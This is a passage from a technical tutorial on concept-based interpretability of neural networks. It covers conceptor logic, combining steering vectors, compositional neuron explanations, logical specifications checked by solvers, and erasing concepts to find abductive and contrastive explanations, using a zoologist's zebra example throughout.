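For each main direction in the examples' activations, let σ be their average squared strength along that direction. The conceptor multiplies the part of any activation that lies along it by σ/(σ + α⁻²), which is between 0 and 1. With α = 10, a direction with σ = 0.09 keeps 90% of its strength. With a larger α, more directions keep most of their strength.

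The logical operations use only the matrices, so the analyst doesn't need the original examples again:

NOT C = I − C

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

"Or" follows from these two, since "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)".

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that "and" needs concepts whose subspaces overlap, while Stein and colleagues found that perpendicular concepts are the ones that combine. Both can be true because adding concept vectors is a different operation from applying "and" to conceptors. Suppose a layer has two numbers, the first measuring stripes and the second horse shape. The two concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a zebra lies at their sum, (1, 1). A conceptor for stripes keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, and one for horse shape does the opposite. "And" keeps only what both conceptors keep, so it turns the zebra's activation into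 (0, 0). "Or" keeps both numbers and leaves the activation unchanged.

Adding two concepts' vectors describes an image that has both properties, while intersecting their subspaces finds what the concepts share. These different operations go by the same word. When the concepts are perpendicular, the intersection contains only the zero vector.

Real concepts usually overlap. If the zoologist's photographs of striped things and of horse-shaped things both show mostly animals, both conceptors will include a third direction, "animal". The table gives the fraction of each direction that passes through, with 0.9 instead of 1 and 0.1 instead of 0.

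| Direction | Stripes | Horse shape | Stripes AND horse shape | Stripes OR horse shape | Stripes AND NOT horse shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Horse shape | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Animal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

"Stripes and horse shape" mainly selects for "animal", so a plain pink pig would match it better than a striped deckchair would. "And" returns only what the two concepts share, which may not be the combination the person had in mind. "Stripes and not horse shape" behaves more as one would hope, because it keeps stripes and removes horse shape, although it also removes "animal".

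### Testing "and" and "not" on a language model

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues made each conceptor from 100 pairs of sentences, pooling both ends of a scale, so their conceptor for sentiment covers both positive and negative sentences. They measured the overlap between two concepts from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), using the ten strongest directions of each. Political leaning and sentiment overlapped by about 0.19, roughly as if two of the ten directions coincided. Views on abortion and views on LGBTQ rights overlapped by about 0.50.

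For each pair, they wrote 300 multiple-choice questions, such as what the government's top priority should be. Each question had one answer involving both concepts, two involving one concept each, and one neutral answer. They then applied the combined conceptors to the activations of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, and recorded the probability it gave to each kind of answer.

| Pair and operation | Kind of answer | Unsteered | Steered |
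|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both concepts | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both concepts | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | 0.22 |

"And not" worked as intended, most clearly for the overlapping pair, where it lowered the probability of the unwanted concept as well as raising that of the wanted one. The experiment supports the claim that "and" needs overlapping concepts less strongly than the algebra does. The probability of a "both" answer rose by 0.06 for the pair with little overlap and by 0.05 for the pair with more. But for politics and sentiment, the pair with little overlap, the model didn't choose the "both" answer more often, and the probability of politics-only answers also rose, from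 0.28 to 0.31. These results cover only two pairs of concepts on one small model, using the best settings for each method.

For steering with one concept, blending the conceptor's output with the original activation disturbed the text less than adding vectors did. The researchers counted a setting as degenerate when it made answers more than twice as long as usual, generally through repetition. With blending, 13% of settings were degenerate, compared with 30% when they added the difference between the concept's average activation and that of random sentences, and 58% when they added the concept's average alone. Replacing the activation entirely with the conceptor's output steered more strongly, but 38% of those settings were degenerate.

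### Steering along several directions at once

Adding two steering vectors is still the obvious way to push a network towards two concepts at once, but results have been mixed. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to the geometry of the vectors. In one small language model, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45. If both have length 1, adding them moves the activation only 0.55 along each, because they partly cancel. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a similarity of 0.46, so adding them at length 1 moves the activation 1.46 along each, which may overshoot. The vectors also differed in length. At one layer, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest and would dominate any plain sum.

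Ghasemi and colleagues' remedy first combines the directions for all the chosen attributes into one subspace. At each word the model writes, the method checks which attributes the activation points away from. It then turns the part of the activation inside the subspace towards those attributes, without changing its length, and leaves the rest alone. Reversing an attribute's direction suppresses it, so the method can handle combinations such as "cautious and not concise". In tests on three models with up to 8 billion weights, another language model rated the effects as stronger and more balanced than those from adding vectors.

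Addition may also fail because the vectors are added at the wrong layer. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors for different attributes, such as output language and conciseness, works reliably when each vector is added at a layer and strength suited to it.

An experiment on factual questions also suggests that the parts of a combination can sit at different layers. To answer "What is the capital of China?", a model has to combine a concept (China) with a relation (capital city). Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for both in Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders at every layer and linked features in neighbouring layers whose strengths rose and fell together across the words of a prompt. After they discarded features that fire on more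 than 1% of ordinary text, the linked features formed a few separate groups. Some groups corresponded to a country or a word, and others to a relation such as "capital city" or "translate into French". Most country groups and all the word groups began at the first layer, while the relation groups were concentrated in later layers.

The researchers then switched off one group and strengthened another. When they replaced China with Nigeria, the network answered the question about China's capital with "Abuja". When they replaced "capital city" with "language", it answered "Chinese". When they replaced both, it answered "English", the official language of Nigeria. The table shows how often each kind of replacement gave the expected answer.

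| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the 90% success rate is close to the 89% expected if the two edits succeeded or failed independently (0.96 × 0.93). That is good evidence that the country and the relation are separate parts that the model combines. On the verb task, joint replacement worked 79% of the time when the new relation was "first letter" but almost never when it was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Some failures mixed the old and new relations. For example, when the researchers tried to move the model from the antonym of "break" to the capitalised form of "include", it answered "Exclude", the capitalised antonym of "include".

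Replacing a country and a relation together succeeded 90% of the time when Deng and colleagues edited whole groups of features, but 75% of the time when they edited only the most influential feature for each. However, they chose the groups partly by hand, and the tasks covered only 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs. Switching off the verb groups also damaged other abilities, and accuracy on the country questions fell from 100% to 73%.

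### Which property belongs to which object

A sum of concept vectors also doesn't show which properties belong to which object. Adding the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" gives the same total for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle. To keep the pairing, a network needs separate activations for each object, or a component that responds to the combination itself, like the third number in the four-folder example.

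In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about images have usable vectors for colour-shape pairs. They studied Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and made vectors for the 36 pairs formed from six colours and six shapes. They computed one set of vectors from averages (mean differences) over single-object images and took another from probes trained to detect each pair.

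To turn a red square (A) into a blue triangle (B), they changed the activation h of every region of the image to

h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B

where v_A and v_B are the two pair vectors, scaled to length 1. This removes whatever points along "red square" and puts the same amount along "blue triangle". The images contained several objects. The edit counted as a success only if the model reported the blue triangle, stopped reporting the red square, and still described a third object correctly.

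| Vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Plain probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probes restricted to ten directions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |

The plain probes failed, which fits the earlier finding that the best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for changing it. Averaged vectors for colours alone, tested on 60 real photographs, succeeded in 85 to 96% of swaps across the three models, so changing a pair without disturbing the other objects was harder than changing a colour.

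These results show that the models have and use a direction for "red square", but not that adding "red" to "square" would produce it, because Savietto and colleagues made every pair vector from images of the pair. Two findings point towards addition. First, pairs that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than pairs that shared neither, and the similarity depended little on which colour or shape they shared. Second, restricting the probe vectors to the ten directions in which they varied most raised their success from almost nothing to between 18% and 47%. If every pair vector were a colour part plus a shape part, all 36 would lie in ten dimensions (five for the six colours and five for the six shapes, after subtracting the average).

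The shared parts lead to errors when a scene contains many objects. Savietto and colleagues showed the models between 2 and 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. Accuracy fell steadily as the concept vector of the most similar other object got closer to the target's. The models tended to miss a purple heart among similar objects, and they could report one that wasn't there if the scene contained a purple star and a blue heart. The link between similarity and accuracy is a correlation across groups of trials, but it held for all three models, and the researchers measured similarity on images of single objects, not on the scenes that the models got wrong.

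The zoologist's test photographs should therefore include plain horses standing next to striped objects. If the network's activations were exact sums, a brown horse beside a striped deckchair would score the same as a zebra along the "stripes plus horse shape" direction. If the network distinguishes the two kinds of photograph, the difference between their average activations gives the zoologist a direction for stripes on the horse. Both kinds should have similar backgrounds and numbers of objects, or the direction will represent the deckchair instead.

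## Writing a multi-concept question as a logical formula

A logical formula can also combine concepts, as in "stripes AND horse shape AND NOT grass". A detector decides whether each concept is present, and the formula connects these decisions with "and", "or" and "not" instead of combining the concepts' vectors. A program can search for the formula that best describes when part of a network responds, or a person can write a formula and have a program check whether the network satisfies it.

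### Finding the formula that fits a neuron

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes such as bathrooms and swimming holes. They wanted to describe what each of the 512 filters (often called neurons) in its last convolutional layer responds to. An earlier method, Network Dissection, gave each neuron the single concept that fitted it best. Mu and Andreas searched for formulas instead, and for one neuron they found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

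The method needs photographs in which somebody has marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. Mu and Andreas used the ADE20k collection, with 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts and colours. They enlarged each neuron's coarse grid of responses to the size of the photograph and counted the neuron as "on" at a pixel if its response there was among its highest 0.5%. A formula also picks out a set of pixels, and the score measures how well the two sets overlap:

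IoU = (pixels where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (pixels where the neuron is on or the formula is true)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a photograph has only eight patches, and the table marks what is in each.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
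| Neuron on | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| Water | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| River | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Blue | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |

The formulas then score as follows.

| Formula | Patches where it is true | Shared with the neuron | In either set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| River | 3, 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Water OR river | 1 to 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Water AND NOT blue | 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
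| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The formula applies to one pixel at a time, so "striped AND horse" covers only pixels that are striped and lie on a horse. An image of a brown horse beside a striped deckchair has no such pixels, so applying "and" to each pixel deals with much of the binding problem.

IoU penalises descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" is true of every picture that activates the neuron, so a measure that uses only those pictures gives it a perfect score. Its IoU is 0.5, while "dog" gets 0.67 and "pet" gets 1. The paper also tested 18 measures by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones, which should lower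 the score. IoU was one of five that passed.

### Searching through billions of formulas

With 1,105 concepts and the connectives "and", "or" and "and not", there are about 12 billion ways to chain three different concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the best ten, extends each of those with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats the extension until the formulas reach a maximum length.

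Longer formulas fitted the neurons better, with the average IoU rising from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Of 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand, 69% had formulas whose concepts made sense together, and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. At an IoU of 0.099, a neuron and its formula share only about a tenth of the pixels that either one covers, so even the long formulas are loose descriptions.

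A beam search can also miss the best formula, because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the best formula. For every partial formula, it computes an upper limit on the score of any longer formula built from it, and it discards the partial formula if another one is certain to score above that limit. On a collection with many overlapping concepts, the beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in a ResNet-18, and for 23% and 39% in two other image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet-161. The formulas it got wrong often involved "and" or "and not". The optimal search raised the average score of the affected ResNet-18 neurons only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077, and took about 96 minutes per neuron.

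Some of the differences did not change the score. With a beam of one, the search on the eight patches would keep "water", then "water AND NOT blue", and end with "(water AND NOT blue) OR river". This formula is true of the same four patches as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so it also scores 0.75. The two formulas differ only on blue rivers, and the photograph has none. La Rosa and Gilpin found a real example in "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The formula suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no photograph in the collection showed a ball pit in a dining room. Anyone reading a formula that contains "not" should look for photographs that could have proved that part wrong.

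### Choosing one's own concepts for the search

A search limited to ADE20k's labels can't return "zebra crossing" or "mane" unless somebody has marked them. In November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin removed this limit in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. The user types a list of concepts, and an open-vocabulary segmentation model marks the pixels that match each one. Such a model can find the regions of an image that match any given words. The search then runs as before. Users can make separate lists, for example for species and body parts, and search one list or all of them together.

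On a scene classifier, the formulas for the strongest responses had an average IoU of 0.079 with these automatic labels and 0.070 with human ones, but the two approaches shared only 56% of their labels. For example, one neuron got "CD player" from the human labels and "video player" from the automatic ones.

The gain was larger for a network that recognises bird species. Its photographs had no human markings, so the older approach had to use photographs from ADE20k, and it described some of the network's neurons as detectors of "pool table" or "car". A hundred people rated how relevant the explanations' concepts were to the task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.51 for the older approach and 4.30 for the open vocabulary.

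Users can also add a missing concept after seeing the results. When La Rosa and Gilpin noticed a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows, they added that concept and the IoU rose. They argue that adding concepts can't distort an explanation, because the search drops any concept that fits worse than the ones it already has. But a longer list gives the search more chances to fit the same photographs, so the final formula needs to be tested on new ones. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this for neuron explanations generally.

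La Rosa and Gilpin found that patterns, which matter a great deal for explanations, are among the things current segmentation models handle poorly. The zoologist should therefore check which pixels the segmentation model marked as striped before relying on a formula that includes "striped".

A good score means that the neuron tends to be active in the same places where the formula is true. Mu and Andreas warn against treating this as causal proof, but they used some formulas to predict how changing an image would affect the network's output. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same switch.

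Newer methods include such checks. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove the object named in the label and compares the neuron's response before and after. The generator sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves traces of its own, so a failed test may not mean the label is wrong. Some labels name something that only appears alongside what activates the neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this by adding images that resemble the neuron's strongest examples but barely activate it.

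### Writing a formula about the whole network

Formulas found by search describe one neuron at a time. The zoologist's question is about the classifier's output, and it already has a logical form. Mangal and colleagues designed a language called Con_spec for writing such questions. It has two kinds of basic statement:

- **Strength.** "wheels > ears" is true of a photograph if the network represents wheels more strongly than ears.
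- **Prediction.** "predict(truck)" is true if "truck" gets the highest class score.

"And", "or" and "not" combine these into longer formulas. "A implies B" is short for "not A, or B", so it is false only when A is true and B is false.

The direction of the implication decides which question the formula asks. "Does it need both stripes and a horse shape to say zebra?" becomes

predict(zebra) ⇒ has(stripes) AND has(horse shape)

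The reverse, "has(stripes) AND has(horse shape) ⇒ predict(zebra)", tests whether the two concepts are enough for the network to predict "zebra". A network that outputs "zebra" for every photograph satisfies this formula but not the first one.

Con_spec defines "has(metallic)" to mean that metallic is stronger than every other concept on a list of rivals, with no separate test for whether metallic is present. The strengths come from CLIP, through the map from the classifier's activations described earlier.

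One of Mangal and colleagues' examples, for a classifier that chooses between cat, dog, bird, car and truck, is

has(metallic) AND has(wheels) AND NOT has(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) OR predict(car)

Suppose a photograph has these invented concept strengths: wheels 0.26, metallic 0.23, wings 0.16, ears 0.14 and hairy 0.11. The classifier scores "truck" highest. The check below uses ears, wings and hairy as the rivals.

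| Part of the formula | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| has(metallic) | 0.23 is above 0.16, 0.14 and 0.11 | True |
| has(wheels) | 0.26 is above 0.16, 0.14 and 0.11 | True |
| has(ears) | 0.14 is above 0.11 but below 0.16 | False |
| Whole condition | True, true, and not false | True |
| predict(truck) OR predict(car) | "Truck" has the highest score | True |
| Formula | True implies true | True |

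If the classifier had chosen "bird", the formula would have been false for this photograph.

### Presence depends on the rivals

The same photograph gives different answers with other lists of rivals.

| Rivals | has(metallic) | has(wheels) | has(ears) | Whole condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, wings, hairy | True | True | False | True |
| Ears, hairy | True | True | True | False |
| All five concepts | False | True | False | False |

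In the second row, the truck "has ears" because ears only needs to be stronger than hairy, even though the truck has neither. In the third, metallic counts as absent because wheels is stronger. At most one concept can be stronger than all the others, so with the full list no photograph is both "metallic" and "wheeled". In both rows the condition is false, which makes the formula true whatever the classifier outputs, even "cat". We would then learn nothing about the classifier from finding that the formula held on every photograph.

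Mangal and colleagues typically avoid the problem in the third row by leaving out rival concepts that are relevant to the image. They call a concept relevant to a class if people marked it in more than 70% of the class's training photographs. But when a question starts from the concepts, this requires knowing roughly what the photograph shows before testing whether the concepts are there. The zoologist should at least report how many photographs meet the condition along with the result.

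Another way to write "and" is to give CLIP a caption for the whole combination, such as "wheels and metallic", and treat it as a single concept. Mangal and colleagues suggest this but left it for later work. It may be unreliable for captions like "a striped horse", because CLIP often confuses which property belongs to which object.

### Checking beyond the test photographs

The easiest check counts how often a formula holds on test photographs. But a formula can hold on every one of them and fail on the next photograph. Mangal and colleagues therefore also tried to prove formulas for a whole region of possible activations. Using the ResNet-18 that they had mapped to CLIP, they checked formulas such as

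predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

The solver, a program for problems with many constraints, looks for an activation that breaks the formula. Here, that means an activation that the classifier labels "truck" but in which "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". If no such activation exists in the region, the formula is proved there. The search takes seconds because the classifier's last layer and the map to CLIP consist of weighted sums. Cosine similarity also divides by the activation's length, but this length cancels out when two concepts are compared in the same activation.

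The region was a box that ran, for each of the 512 numbers in the activation, from the lowest to the highest value among photographs that the network called "truck". Such a box contains many activations that no photograph would produce. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the truck photographs range from (2, 1) to (4, 3), with the first number always 1 more than the second. If the wheels score minus the ears score equals the first number minus the second, wheels scores higher in every photograph. But the box also contains (2, 3), where ears scores higher, so the solver would report a counterexample.

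Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only single comparisons that had held on more than 95% of the training photographs, not the formula with metallic, wheels and ears. They measured how far each comparison could fail within a box. The failures were smaller in boxes made only from correctly classified photographs, and smaller still when they split each class into about ten tighter boxes. Three of the tighter boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had no failures, but each contained only a single activation. When they tested CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every formula, even in boxes extending only a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the average. They conclude that such properties hold only in small regions, and attribute many of the failures to unrealistic activations in the boxes.

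Small changes to real photographs can also change how often a formula holds, so its record on ordinary photographs can guarantee little. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) altered the same network's test photographs to mislead it, using changes too small for people to notice. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 0%. Most of the comparisons that should hold for trucks, including "wheels > tail", held on a noticeably different share of the altered photographs, though a few, such as "rectangular > horns", hardly changed. The study covered one network and one collection of photographs.

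### When the concept scores are wrong

A formula can be false because the classifier made a mistake or because the concept scores are wrong. Comparisons involving "text" often failed for trucks, but they also failed when Mangal and colleagues used CLIP's own activations, so the problem may be CLIP's vector for "text" rather than the classifier.

Hu and colleagues tried to find where the classifier's errors arose by mapping its activations into CLIP's space and giving them to CLIP's own classifier. Of 163 photographs that the ResNet-18 got wrong, CLIP labelled 145 correctly when given the photographs directly. For 84 of these, CLIP also chose the right label from the mapped activation, which suggests that the activation contained the necessary information and the final layer used it incorrectly. For the other 61, the error seems to have been in the activation itself. The same test could help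 the zoologist interpret a broken formula, as long as the map is accurate.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP's captions can be ambiguous and are imprecise for similar shapes such as circles and octagons. They also object that Con_spec uses a single layer, while simple concepts may be clearest in earlier ones. They propose attaching a probe for each concept at whichever layer suits it. Each probe has its own threshold, so several concepts can be present at once and no list of competing concepts is needed. This method requires a set of labelled photographs for each concept.

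Because probes give degrees of confidence, Dankworth and Schwalbe use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. "Not a" is 1 − a, and "a and b" can be the product, the smaller of the two, or a + b − 1 (with a minimum of 0). The choice can change the result. Suppose the network gives red 0.9, octagonal 0.8 and stop sign 0.3, and the rule is "red and octagonal implies stop sign", read as "not (red and octagonal and not stop sign)". The rule is then 0.50 true using the product, 0.30 using the smaller value and 0.60 using a + b − 1.

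Dankworth and Schwalbe want to search for the smallest change to an image that breaks such a rule, for instance by making the network detect red and an octagon but no stop sign. They have worked out the theory but not run experiments. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to language models. It uses detectors for elements such as "making a threat" and "payment processing", which a safety team can combine with "and", "or" and "not".

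### What a true formula leaves open

Even with perfect detectors and realistic photographs, a formula records only which concepts occur together with a prediction. The table shows which of four photographs each of four networks labels "zebra". Each network uses a different rule.

| The network says "zebra" if it detects | Zebra on grass | Plain horse on grass | Striped deckchair indoors | Striped deckchair on grass |
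|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and a horse shape | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stripes or a horse shape | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stripes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stripes and grass | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If the test photographs show only zebras on grass, "predict(zebra) ⇒ has(stripes) AND has(horse shape)" is true for all four networks. Adding plain horses makes the formula false for the second network, and adding the indoor deckchair makes it false for the third as well. It stays true for the fourth until the photographs include a striped deckchair on a lawn.

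In Con_spec, "and" applies to the whole photograph, so a picture of a brown horse beside a striped deckchair meets both conditions. A classifier that called it a zebra would still satisfy the formula, and the zoologist would have to look at the photograph to notice the mistake.

Well-chosen photographs can therefore show that a formula is false, but there may always be another concept, like grass, that nobody thought to vary. Erasing concepts from the activation is a more direct test of whether the network depends on them, because the rest of the picture stays the same.

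## Testing which sets of concepts a prediction depends on

Canizales and colleagues erase concepts in sets because erasing one concept at a time can't distinguish a classifier that uses neither stripes nor horse shapes from one that requires at least one of them.

### Enough to keep a label, or enough to change it

Suppose an analyst has a photograph, the label k that the classifier gave it, and a vocabulary of concepts. As before, z is the photograph's activation and g the part of the network after it. For each concept, a list b of ones and zeros records whether the analyst keeps it (1) or erases it (0). A set X of concepts is sufficient if

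g(erase(z, b)) = k for every b that keeps all of X

A set of concepts X is sufficient if the label stays the same whichever concepts outside X the analyst erases. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label and that contains no smaller set whose erasure does. Both definitions compare a set only with the sets inside it, so one photograph can have two abductive explanations, one with a single concept and the other with five.

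The two toy networks, AND and OR, each score a photograph with both concepts (a = b = 1), and a score above 0.5 means "zebra".

| Erased | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Zebra | Zebra |
| a | Not zebra | Zebra |
| b | Not zebra | Zebra |
| a and b | Not zebra | Not zebra |
| **Abductive explanations** | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |
| **Contrastive explanations** | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |

If {stripes} and {horse shape} are separate contrastive explanations, the label needs both concepts, but if they are separate abductive explanations, either concept alone is enough for the label.

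*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general rule behind the swap. A set of concepts is an abductive explanation exactly when it shares at least one concept with every contrastive explanation, and removing any concept from the set would make this false. The rule also holds with the two kinds of explanation exchanged, so a complete list of one kind is enough to work out the other.

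### Three ways to erase a concept

Canizales and colleagues map the classifier's activation into CLIP's space, erase concepts using vectors made from captions, and map the result back for the classifier to label. They compare three erasure methods, which can give different results even in two dimensions. Suppose the stripes vector is (1, 0), the horse-shape vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (1, 1). A concept's score is the dot product of its vector with the activation.

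| After erasing stripes by | Activation | Stripes score | Horse-shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Nothing erased) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Subtracting the part along the stripes vector | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Orthogonal erasure | (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 |
| SpLiCE | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Plain subtraction also weakens the horse shape because the two vectors overlap. Orthogonal erasure, the researchers' own method, avoids this. It looks for the activation closest to the original in which the erased concepts score zero and all the others keep their scores:

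r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, t lists the target scores, and G⁺ is the inverse of CᵀC (or a substitute when CᵀC has no inverse). The drawback in this example is a larger edit, which makes the activation longer than before.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that writes an activation as a sum of a few concept vectors with non-negative weights. Here the activation is 0.25 times the stripes vector plus 1.25 times the horse-shape vector. Erasing stripes sets its weight to zero, but the activation still has some stripes score because the horse-shape vector points partly towards stripes.

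For SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 concepts per image, chosen from 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. The rebuilt activations classify images almost as accurately as the originals but are not very close to them. This is a problem for erasure, because the activation changes even if the analyst erases nothing. For VGG19, rebuilding the activation often changed the predicted label by itself, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for that network.

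LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced, uses example data instead of a geometric rule. They prove that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same with and without the concept. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change. For a single yes-or-no concept, its formula comes down to

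r = z − δ [w · (z − μ)] / (w · δ)

where μ is the overall average, δ is the mean difference and w is the best linear probe. It therefore reads the concept with the probe and removes it along the mean difference, the two vectors that the zoologist already has. In the earlier two-number example, where striped photographs averaged (3, 1) and the rest (1, 1), LEACE turns an activation (z₁, z₂) into (z₂ + 1, z₂). Both averages become (2, 1). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to plain subtraction when the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction.

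The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example of horizontal and vertical stripes that push a number in opposite directions, the averages already match, so LEACE changes nothing and a later layer can still detect stripes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank photographs usefully when the averages are equal. For example, if a third of the striped photographs score +4 and the rest score −2, their average is 0, but an unstriped photograph that scores 0 outranks two thirds of the striped ones.

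Canizales and colleagues centre CLIP's activations on the average image, so erasing a concept sets it to about its level in that average rather than removing it entirely. If an image has less of the concept than average, its strength is negative, and erasing the concept raises it to the average. CLIP's activations have 512 numbers, so orthogonal erasure of 300 concepts leaves at least 212 directions untouched, and a "sufficient" set of concepts is sufficient only together with whatever those directions contain.

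### Searching through the sets

A vocabulary of 300 concepts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets. The simplest of the three searches goes through the 45,150 sets of one or two concepts, skipping any that contain an explanation it has already found.

A faster search, adapted from earlier work on explanations made of pixels and other low-level features, uses the rule that connects the two kinds of explanation. It picks a minimal set that shares a concept with every contrastive explanation found so far, erases all other concepts and checks the label. If the label stays the same, the set is sufficient, and the search shrinks it to an abductive explanation by dropping one concept at a time. If the label changes, the erased concepts contain a contrastive explanation, and the search shrinks them to one in the same way. The table shows this search on a photograph with stripes, a horse shape and a mane,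 using a network that outputs "zebra" when it detects stripes and either a horse shape or a mane.

| Concepts kept | Label | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not zebra | Contrastive: {horse shape, mane} |
| Horse shape | Not zebra | Contrastive: {stripes} |
| Stripes, horse shape | Zebra | Abductive: {stripes, horse shape} |
| Stripes, mane | Zebra | Abductive: {stripes, mane} |

No candidates remain after the fourth check, so the list is complete. The first contrastive explanation shows that the horse shape and the mane can replace each other.

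The remaining search takes the explanations found for individual photographs and tries each one on every other photograph in the same group, to find explanations that many photographs share.

### The shortcut and how it fails

Checking that a set of concepts is sufficient requires trying every way of erasing the others. If the set contains ten of 300 concepts, there are 2²⁹⁰ ways to erase the rest. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to guarantee sufficiency for ordinary input features with a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region. Such programs work poorly on large networks.

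Canizales and colleagues instead assume that the part of the network after the activation is monotonic, meaning that if the label stays the same when some concepts are erased, restoring any of them never changes it. Testing a set then takes only one pass through the network, with every concept outside the set erased. If the label stays the same, it would also stay the same with only some of those concepts erased.

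The assumption fails for an exclusive-or network. Its score is 1 when exactly one concept is present, so a photograph with a = b = 1 scores 0 and gets the label "not zebra". Erasing either concept alone raises the score to 1 and changes the label, but erasing both leaves the score at 0 and the label unchanged. The shortcut tests the empty set by erasing both concepts, so it accepts the empty set as sufficient, and an analyst would conclude that neither concept matters. The correct explanations are the same as for AND, with {a, b} as the abductive explanation and {a} and {b} as the contrastive ones.

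The assumption can also fail when the label depends on a simple weighted sum. Suppose a zebra stands in a stable, and the classifier says "zebra" if

2 × stripes + 2 × horse shape − 3 × stable

is above 0. With all three present, the sum is 1. Erasing either stripes or the horse shape lowers it to −1, so the label needs both. But if the analyst keeps only the stripes, the stable disappears too, the sum is 2, and the stripes seem to be enough. The faster search can then return the answers for an OR network when the truth is AND.

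| | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | {stripes, horse shape} | {stripes} and {horse shape} |
| Search with the shortcut | {stripes} and {horse shape} | {stripes, horse shape} |

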